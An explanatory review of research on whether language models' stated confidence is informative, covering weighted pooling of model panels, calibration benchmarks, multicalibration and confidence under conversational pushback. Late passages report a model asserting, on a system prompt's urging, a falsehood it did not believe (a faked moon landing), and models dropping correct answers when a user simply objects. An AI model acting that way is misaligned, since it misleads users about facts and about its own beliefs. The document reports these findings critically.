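Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied the idea to panels of language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU with four options per question and the harder MMLU-Pro with up to ten, and asked each model to state a probability for every option. One fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds. Each model's weight in a subject came from its average logarithmic score on that subject's seeds, a score that penalizes confident errors heavily. The final answer was the option with the highest weighted average probability.

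One panel contained three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. The mixed panel contained those three and four others, two of them fairly small. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Strong panel, MMLU | Strong panel, MMLU-Pro | Mixed panel, MMLU | Mixed panel, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.75 | 87.77 | 93.62 | 87.97 |
| Equal averaging | 93.86 | 86.02 | 92.10 | 83.81 |
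| Weighting by accuracy | 94.14 | 86.45 | 92.72 | 85.30 |
| Weighting by logarithmic score | 94.04 | 88.03 | 94.27 | 87.78 |

Among similar models, weighting hardly matters. For the strong panel, it gained 0.2 points over equal averaging on MMLU. It gained two points on MMLU-Pro, but the three models were not very similar there, since Claude answered 88% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 74%. In the mixed panel, the weaker models brought the equal average about four points below Claude's score on MMLU-Pro, and weighting recovered nearly all of that loss. A user who had put the same seed questions to all seven models and then used only the best one would have done as well, with a seventh of the queries.

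Pooling reduced confident errors. On MMLU-Pro, Claude alone gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for the weighted mixed panel. Equal averaging also reached 1.8%, so weighting by track record doesn't account for the reduction.

In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, weighting by logarithmic score beat weighting by accuracy by 2.5 points. Some or all of that gain may come from more unequal weights, rather than from useful information in the models' stated probabilities that their accuracy doesn't capture. Zheng and Zhang apparently put both scores through the same exponential formula, and accuracies differ much less than logarithmic scores do. Based on each model's overall results, the most trusted model would have got only about 1.3 times the weight of the least trusted under accuracy weighting, and about 3.2 times under the logarithmic score.

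Weighting panel members separately for each subject improved accuracy most, compared with using one set of weights for all subjects, when some members were reliable in only one subject. Zheng and Zhang expanded the panel of three strong models with five artificial experts, each accurate in one subject and unreliable in the others. On business questions, equal averaging was right 98% of the time, a single set of weights 88%, and separate weights 100%. The gain was smaller when the artificial experts were instead generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal averaging was right 67% of the time, a single set of weights 85%, and separate weights 89%. Real models' strengths may not divide so neatly by subject.

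Using separate weights for each subject also requires more seed questions. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, separate weights gave 85.9% accuracy with five seed questions per subject, compared with 86.5% for one set of weights across all subjects. With 50 per subject, separate weights did better, at 87.4% against 86.8%. Combining subjects is therefore better when the track record is short.

### Average scores and total scores

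Zheng and Zhang call their method "Cooke-style", but the weights are not Cooke's. They use no test of statistical accuracy, no separate information score and no cutoff, and the logarithmic score of single answers is one of the scores that Nane and Cooke consider generally unfit for weighting experts. If Sᵢ is the average logarithmic score of model i on the seeds, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / (sum of exp(Sⱼ) over all models)

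The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean, so each model's weight is proportional to the probability it typically gives to the right answer. Suppose one model typically gives the truth 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. Their weights are

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 and 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.38

Now suppose the user adds up the scores over ten seed questions instead of averaging them. The weights become proportional to 0.8¹⁰ and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.107 and 0.001, which gives the better model a weight of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Adding the scores leaves the weaker model with almost no influence, while averaging the same scores gives it more than a third.

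Bayes' rule prescribes total scores for working out which of these two models produces the true probabilities, assuming that one of them does and that the questions are independent. After enough questions, it gives one model a probability close to 1, even if neither is any good. Weights based on average scores become more stable with more seeds, but not more extreme.

Neither Zheng and Zhang's weighting nor total-score weighting is correct in general. A user can choose weights between the two by multiplying the average score by a number before taking the exponential. Multiplying by 1 gives Zheng and Zhang's weights, and multiplying by the number of seed questions gives the total-score weights. In Zheng and Zhang's panels with artificial experts, moderate multipliers improved the results and very large ones made them less robust. The right multiplier depends on whether the models make different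 mistakes, so a user would have to test it on questions that were not used to set the weights.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Once the weights are set, there are two common ways to combine probabilities. Both the classical model and Zheng and Zhang use linear pooling, an ordinary weighted average:

pooled probability = sum of wᵢpᵢ

Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this gives a weighted geometric mean of the odds. One advantage over linear pooling is that updating every model on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

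The two methods differ most when one model is extreme. Suppose three equally weighted models put the chance that an answer is right at 90%, 90% and 0.1%. The linear pool gives 60%, in line with the majority. The logarithmic pool gives 30%, because the third model's near-certainty outweighs the other two estimates. If the third estimate were 0%, the logarithmic pool would also give 0%, whatever the other two were. Chatbots readily give extreme figures, so linear pooling is safer for people who don't correct those figures first.

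On a yes-or-no question, neither pool can be more confident than its most confident member. If two models start from even odds and each reach 80% from independent evidence, each has odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these to get 16 to 1, or 94%. Both pools give 80%, which is right only if the models relied on the same evidence. Linear pooling can also make the combined confidence too low when members disagree. This may partly explain why the weighted mixed panel had an expected calibration error of 0.17 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.14 for Claude alone, even though it made fewer confident errors.

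Users who ask several chatbots for a range should avoid averaging the endpoints. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead splits the probability between the two original ranges. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke discuss, endpoint averaging failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18, while the best single expert failed it in 7. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that when experts give single estimates instead of ranges, their errors include so many extreme values that adding more experts may not stabilize the average.

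### Errors that models share

A pool improves on its members when their mistakes cancel out. If n models have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, seven models are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

Zheng and Zhang don't report how far their models' errors overlapped, but their results allow a rough check. On MMLU, the three strong models were wrong on 6.5%, 6.25% and 14.7% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right on 97.8% of the questions, and a majority vote would have been right at least that often. The vote was right on 94.2%. On MMLU-Pro, it was right on 87.0%, compared with at least 92.0% if errors had been independent. Hard questions,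 faulty answer keys and similar training data would each produce some of this overlap. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

Human experts have the same problem. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke measured where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts for less than 2%. When a true value surprised one expert, it tended to surprise the others in the same direction.

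Weighting cannot remove an error that every model makes. If all the models give 90% to the same wrong answer, the pool gives it 90% under any weights. The user won't see the problem in the seed scores either, because the weights depend only on differences between models. A mistake that halves the probability every model gives to the right answer lowers all their scores equally and leaves the weights unchanged. The user can detect the error only by scoring the pool itself on questions with known answers, as Cooke does with the combined expert. Someone who relies on several chatbots therefore has to record the pool's stated confidence and results as well as each chatbot's.

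## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness in current models

Recording a chatbot's results is useful only if its "90%" answers are right more often than its "60%" answers. People who favor discounting all stated confidence expect this difference to be negligible, while those who favor weighting it by track record expect the difference to be large enough to justify the effort. Two 2026 studies measured stated confidence in more than 20 models, including several of the leading ones from 2025 and early 2026.

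### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues tested six chat models and five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They told each model to give a probability that honestly reflected how likely its answer was to be right. They found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. They had registered their main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick flattering ones afterwards.

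The paper's detailed tables imply lower averages than its headline. If every question counts equally, average confidence was about 81% and accuracy about 72%. The gap is nine points either way, but it varied a great deal between tests. These figures, calculated from the same tables, are averages over the eleven models:

| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
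| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

In the last test, models were given answers, nearly half of them false, and told that these were their own earlier answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that this framing alone raised confidence by 18 points on average, so it could account for most of the gap. Confidence in the supplied answers also varied widely by model, averaging 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for OpenAI's o3, which was close to the 52% that were true.

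Four models solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, which came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and was right 36% of the time, while o3 stated 82% and was right 97% of the time. A user who chose the more confident of these two models would have picked the one that was usually wrong. The puzzle results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues excluded any question that some model had not answered in a usable form.

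### Predicting age at death

In the life-expectancy test, *LifeEval*, as in *ProbabilityBench*, researchers can calculate the true chance that an answer is right. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and give the probability that the guess is within five years. The sex, age and margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary between questions.

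The true probability comes from official American life tables, which give the chance that a person of a given age and sex will die within the year. Let q(i) be that chance at age i, a the age already reached, and S(i) the chance of surviving from a to i. Then

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a + 1)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1))

chance that a guess of k is within r years = sum of S(i)q(i) for ages i from k − r to k + r

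For example, take a man of 90 whose chance of dying is 16% at 90, 18% at 91 if he is still alive, and 20% at 92. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers all three ages, so its chance of being right is

0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.45

A model that states 45% for this guess has the right number, whenever the man dies.

The models' stated confidence rose with the margin, but far too little. When the margin was one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

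The test also separates confidence from accuracy, because the models were about equally good at guessing ages. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and ten of the eleven models came within four points of that. What they said about those guesses differed enormously:

| Model | True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Fall in confidence per 10 points of difficulty |
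|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 53% | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 50% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 0.0 |

Difficulty here means 100% minus the best possible chance of being right, so a model that tracked it perfectly would lower its confidence by ten points for every ten points of difficulty. The last column is derived from the study's regression of overconfidence on difficulty, assuming each model's guesses were close to the best possible. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence regardless of difficulty, so its confidence was uninformative on this test, as someone who ignores stated confidence would expect.

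The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Part of the reasoning models' success may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs that the model was using specific figures from the life tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses. On the 692 where it found no evidence, Sonnet 3.7's expected calibration error was 0.037, about the same as on all 751. Good calibration on this test therefore didn't require a memorized table, although the judge was also one of the models being tested.

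A high correlation shows only that a model can turn visible difficulty into a sensible probability. The margin and the age are in the question, so anyone can see that a guess is safer with a margin of 20 years than with a margin of one. The bookkeeper's tax questions don't indicate how hard they are, and the bookkeeper needs the chatbot to detect when one of two similar-looking answers is wrong.

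### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People are most overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident on easy ones, a finding Michael and colleagues trace to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff from 1977. Much of the effect can arise from statistics alone, without a motive such as pride.

If a chatbot is right on 50% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones, gets equal numbers of each, and cannot tell them apart, its best policy is to state 70% confidence every time. It is then perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. But a researcher who sorts the questions by difficulty will find it overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones.

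Most models can partly tell hard questions from easy ones. Let q be the true chance of being right on a question, m its average over all questions, and q plus a random error the model's impression of it. If q and the error are roughly normally distributed, the best estimate moves only a fraction k of the way from m to the impression, where

k = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of the error)

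Averaged over questions with the same q, a model that states its best estimate will then have

overconfidence = (1 − k)(m − q)

This is positive when a question is harder than average and negative when it is easier. It disappears only when k is 1, meaning the model judges difficulty without error. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it produces a hard-easy effect even in a reporter that is as well calibrated as its information allows.

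In the life-expectancy test, the true chance rose by 82 points between the smallest margin and the largest, while stated confidence rose by 46, which gives a k of about 0.56. But regression cannot be the whole explanation, because under the formula overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones should cancel out, and the models were still overconfident by seven points on average. The models also had all the information they needed to judge difficulty, so a model that misjudges the chance of being within one year is using that information badly.

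The cause of the hard-easy effect matters because users see the stated percentage, not how hard the question is. If the effect comes only from regression, the percentages are right on average and users have nothing to correct. The effect then reflects the model's limited ability to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, which adjusting the percentages can't improve. If the percentages are also too high overall, users can correct that excess using the model's track record.

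### ConfidenceBench and its random guesser

*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tested 15 models three times on each of 200 questions, in four groups of 50. The first author wrote the questions by hand and kept them private, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Spatial questions involve working out, for instance, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematical questions need a precise calculation. Word-lookup questions require finding a specific word, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last group covers facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

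Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A reporter who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% expects a score of

0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875

Five of the models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser. The guesser scores well because it is nearly always wrong and states low confidence, but its answers are useless. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191. It answered 67.3% of the questions correctly, so a user who gave every answer a 67.3% chance of being right would have scored 0.220, worse than a user who believed the model's stated percentages.

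The Brier score mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence, so it is better to compare each model with its own base rate. By that standard, taking stated confidence at face value beat blanket discounting for 12 of the 15 models. Comparing a model with another model or a person of similar accuracy also helps separate the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 70.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.183, while a human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Nearly all of that difference must come from how well their confidence tracked which answers were right.

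The result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it doesn't establish that people are as good as the best models. It does show that much better confidence estimates were possible on these questions than most models gave. The difference between 0.103 and 0.105 means little, since Claude Opus 4.6's score typically varied by 0.006 between runs.

A discounter could also object that the four groups make confidence look more useful than it is. The volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial questions, 88% of the mathematical ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. (These average 66%, which doesn't match the reported total of 70.5%.) Someone who ignored stated confidence and assigned each question its group's rate would expect a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.224 for assigning 66% to every question. So much of a model's apparent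 skill can come from recognizing that some questions, such as one about a kiosk in Madrid, are unanswerable. Users can often do that themselves. Stated confidence is worth more to them if it also separates right from wrong answers within a group, and the overall scores don't show how well it does this.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Within each generation, the larger model also scored better than the smaller one. Accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in Anthropic's newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5, but its Brier score was better, at 0.145 compared with 0.183.

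### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers could make models' stated confidence more accurate by changing what training and testing reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because ordinary tests give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer.

They propose giving one point for a right answer, telling the model a confidence threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model whose answer has a chance q of being right then expects

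q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when q is above t. At a threshold of 80%, an error costs four points. A user whose checks take two minutes and whose errors waste ten faces the same trade-off.

Announcing the penalty may not be enough, since the models in the earlier experiment abstained at about the same rate whatever the penalty. They may first need training that actually applies the penalty.

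Such training can use a proper scoring rule instead of a single threshold. The reward that Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B was one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence p. Its expected value is

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, q, which earns an average reward of q². Since q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states q would average −q(1 − q), and it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

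The logarithmic score doesn't combine with accuracy so neatly. One point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score gives an honest model

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

At a q of 60%, this is −0.07. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns zero. The reward would therefore favor deliberate nonsense over an honest answer that is more likely right than wrong. Awarding more points for right answers shrinks the range of q in which this happens but never removes it.

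Training may not reach a reward's optimum, even when that optimum is the right one. This reward corrected only Qwen3-8B's average confidence until the model had learned to use the whole confidence scale. That correction adds almost nothing for users who keep a record of the model's accuracy, since they could make it themselves. Training helps these users more when it increases the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which they can't do from a record.

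### Results for late-2026 models

Both large studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers' documents give some indirect evidence about their recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, includes a test much like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed. The model answers factual questions on 41 topics without web access, gaining a point for each right answer, losing one for each wrong answer, and scoring zero when it abstains. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

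Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, so even if it never abstained, it was wrong on at most 21.5% of the questions, and at least 78% of the answers it gave were right. It abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the two increases were about equal. If Mythos 5.1 mostly repeated its predecessor's answers and added new ones, the new ones were right about half the time. Those additions would barely change the test score, but they would hurt a user who needs 80% certainty and assumes an answer is safe whenever the model doesn't say "I don't know".

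Abstaining conveys only two levels of confidence, since a model either answers or doesn't, and a model may use it differently from a percentage. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to contradict its own stated beliefs when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) pushed it to. For instance, it would claim that the moon landing was faked, because it judged that the claim would do little harm. This test didn't involve percentages either, but it gives users a reason to be wary of a chatbot's stated confidence when they can't see the operator's instructions.

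OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes its chapter on hallucinations to performance in cases that users had flagged. Those cases can show whether a new model repeats known kinds of mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes overall, because users flag only the errors they notice, and a confident error is easy to miss.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the developer's report on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2, the newest Claude, for biological research. The developer describes the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overrated minor variations on existing work. This is a judgement about how the model assessed ideas, not a comparison of percentages with outcomes. Novelty is hard to check, and a user would need an expert's opinion on many ideas to build a track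 record for it.

The results already given for two models newer than those in the large studies are more useful to users. Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident about mouth diseases, which it usually diagnosed correctly, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about open conjectures, which it rarely settled. The models and tasks both differ, but the hard-easy effect would predict this contrast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for users' hardest projects, so Astra's users have particular reason to check whether it also shows the effect.

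### Informative, inflated and flat confidence

Some models' stated confidence does carry information. In *ConfidenceBench*, believing the model's uncorrected percentages gave a clearly better Brier score than using its base rate for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and every version of GPT-5 tested. These are also the models in that study closest to what people use now.

Three models failed that comparison, but not for the same reason. The difference shows in the minimum improvement that correcting their stated confidence from a track record would have produced. Murphy's formula measures miscalibration as an average of squared gaps, which is always at least the square of the average gap. Correcting the percentages therefore improves the Brier score on the same answers by at least the square of the expected calibration error.

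| Model | Blanket discounting | Face-value reliance | Track-record weighting, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.244 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.247 | 0.367 | 0.249 |

Believing Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no better than ignoring it, yet that confidence, though inflated, still carried plenty of information about which answers were correct. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Claude Sonnet 4. Weighting by track record makes the most difference for these two models, because both believing and ignoring their stated confidence waste that information. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit on new answers, since it uses the same 200 questions to correct the confidence and to score the result.

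For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the calculation does not guarantee any gain from track-record weighting. Such weighting can't do worse than discounting on the same answers, so its true figure is at most 0.247. The model stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly every answer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found little relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. These results support discounting, as do Claude Haiku 3's on life expectancy. The results for small models that state 95% for nearly everything come close to supporting it.

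A model's stated confidence can also be informative on one test and barely vary on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well at predicting ages at death, but on true-or-false trivia its stated confidence averaged 99.35% and it was right 84.9% of the time. With an average that high, at most 6.5% of its answers could have had a stated confidence of 90% or less. Even if all of those were wrong, more than half of its errors had a stated confidence above 90%.

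Users also can't tell from a model's age whether its stated confidence is informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and from the same company, but its percentages were far less informative.

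## Whether a record carries over to new fields, conversations and versions

Even when a model's stated confidence is informative, a record of it covers only the questions a user has already asked. Suppose the bookkeeper's chatbot stated 90% confidence in 100 answers and 90 were right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But with that same stated confidence, it got 68 of 69 payroll questions right (99%) and only 22 of 31 questions about foreign income (71%).

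Pooling the two fields can lead the bookkeeper to check too few answers or too many. If a check takes two minutes and an error wastes ten, the threshold for relying on an answer is 80%. The pooled record is above that, so the bookkeeper would rely on every answer. The nine foreign-income errors would then waste 90 minutes, when checking all 31 foreign-income answers would have taken 62. If an error wastes an hour instead, the threshold is about 97%. The pooled record is below that, so the bookkeeper would check every answer. Checking the payroll answers would then take 138 minutes and prevent one error that would have wasted 60.

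Splitting the record by field fixes this example, but there are many ways to split it. A question about this year's relief on foreign dividends is a tax question, a numerical question, a question on a recent topic and perhaps a hard one, and the chatbot may have a different record in each class. Choosing between these classes is what philosophers call the reference-class problem. The records for two classes don't determine the record for questions that belong to both. If the chatbot got 80 of 100 numerical questions right and 60 of 100 questions on recent topics right, and ten questions were in both groups, it could have got all ten right or all ten wrong. The ideal class would contain only questions exactly like the new one, but the chatbot has probably never answered any.

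### Calibration within many groups at once

Multicalibration, a standard that computer scientists introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. For each group, the error is

sum over confidence levels of (share of all answers that are in the group at that level) × |stated confidence − share right|

and the multicalibration error is the largest of these. The bookkeeper's chatbot has a plain calibration error of zero and a multicalibration error of 0.059. Since the formula weights each group by its size, a low score can hide a bad field that rarely comes up. If only one answer in 100 were about foreign income, the same 19-point gap would add just 0.002.

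Multicalibration is hard to verify. Dai and colleagues tested the usual estimate of multicalibration error in simulated worlds where they knew the true probabilities. They scored those probabilities against sampled outcomes, using 53 groups in one world and 45 in another. The real error was zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, because it takes the largest of many gaps and chance alone makes some of them large.

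A user who splits a record by field faces the same problem. Suppose the answers a chatbot gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in each of 20 fields, and the user has checked 25 such answers per field. There is a 49% chance that at least one field shows six or more errors, which makes the chatbot look 76% accurate or worse there. The user may then distrust it in that field because of bad luck.

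A user who turns a record into separate estimates for each field is attempting multicalibration, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) works out how many examples this requires. If ε is the largest acceptable error, plain calibration needs roughly 1/ε² examples, while multicalibration needs roughly 1/ε³ when the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples for plain calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. With a fixed list of groups, multicalibration also needs roughly 1/ε² examples, but ten yes-or-no properties can divide questions into 1,024 combinations.

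### How much fields differ

The broadest comparison of fields is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows the AUROC of those ratings (0.5 is chance).

| Field | Average of 33 models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.889 |
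| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.726 | 0.619 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.825 | 0.754 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.623 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.816 | 0.485 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.780 | 0.573 |

Applied questions (including law, medicine and accounting) ranked first in all 500 of Cacioli's resamples. Models also got them wrong most often, so they didn't rank first because they were easy. The results for individual models are much less reliable. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, the median correlation between a model's pattern across fields in one half and its pattern in the other was only 0.16. Good models make few errors in each field, and AUROC depends heavily on those errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between applied questions and science is too large to be due to chance, but most such gaps could be.

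Fields may also be the wrong way to group questions. Cacioli compared how well confidence worked across models and found that two subjects from the same field were no more alike than two from different fields. A user who keeps one record for "science" may be grouping questions that have little in common in this respect. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) compared grouping questions by topic with grouping them by features of the model's written reasoning. Topic gave a better Brier score than the best reasoning-based result on one set of factual questions (0.114 against 0.126) but a worse one on another (0.185 against 0.174).

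Law looks worse in *I-CALM* (2026), which tested GPT-4o mini on a harder exam. Law and engineering were the worst calibrated subjects, with an expected calibration error of about 0.45 in law. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cacioli's result, because inflated confidence can still be informative. A separate record for law would correct the inflation.

Medical training does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence will be reliable on medical questions. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a model with extra medical training answered questions about medical images with an average calibration error of 44%, compared with 28% for a general model. The medical model's AUROC was 0.49, which means its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so no track record could have made that confidence useful. The two models also differed in other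 ways, so this is only weak evidence that the medical training caused the poor results.

### Borrowing a correction from other questions

A user with no track record for a model in a new field might use its record from a neighboring field. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this on two sets of maths problems, one easier than the other, using a recalibration map, a rule that turns a model's confidence into an estimated chance of being right. A map fitted on the easier set improved calibration on the harder one, but a map fitted on the harder set generally made calibration worse on the easier one.

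The study used token probabilities, but simple arithmetic suggests that stated confidence would behave similarly. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence and is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Replacing the 95% with its accuracy on easy questions cuts the error on hard questions only from 35 points to 30. Replacing it with its accuracy on hard questions raises the error on easy questions from 5 points to 30. If a model is overconfident, users who adjust its confidence by its record on easier questions will correct too little, and those who use its record on harder questions can correct too much.

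A track record may carry over only partly when people write differently. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) used normal text to fit a map that corrects a model's stated confidence, then put the same text in capitals. The model, which makes decisions instead of chatting, fell from 68% accuracy to 50%, and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the error to 0.169, while a map fitted on the capitals reduced it to 0.116. The old map therefore achieved 63% of the possible improvement. For a version of the model with further training, it achieved only 38%.

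### What happens later in a conversation

Most tests record a model's first answer, but users ask follow-up questions and object to answers they doubt. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models factual questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. Depending on the question set, the calibration error of stated confidence rose by 9 to 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 15 for Qwen2.5 7B, and at most 5 for Gemma 2 9B.

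Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested which part of a user's objection causes the damage by keeping Qwen2.5 7B's first answers to 200 trivia questions fixed and changing only the user's reply. Of those first answers, 59.5% were correct.

| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Objects without giving another answer | 12 | 71 | 30% |
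| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

When the user replied only "I think that's wrong", the model's accuracy halved, so the record of its first answers no longer applied. Its stated confidence fell by 8 to 16 points after each of these four replies, even when its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, so the change in confidence didn't show whether the new answer was better. Only this model showed that pattern, and Phi-4's confidence moved the other way. Asking again was also a poor way to check an answer. Of 81 answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once, further repetitions up to the fifth turn corrected two, and asking in a new chat corrected none.

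An experiment at Google DeepMind helps explain why a model's confidence is unstable in conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model with a known accuracy. They measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, after adjusting them to match its accuracy.

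If advice that is right 70% of the time contradicts a model's answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, so a model that was 80% confident should drop to 63%. When advice contradicted Gemma, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a drop that large would take the model's confidence to about 37% and reverse its answer. When advice agreed with Gemma, its confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

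Seeing its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. With no new information, Gemma's final confidence was 21 points too high when it could see that answer and almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. A chatbot normally sees its earlier answers, so its confidence may rise when the user asks a neutral question and fall sharply when the user objects.

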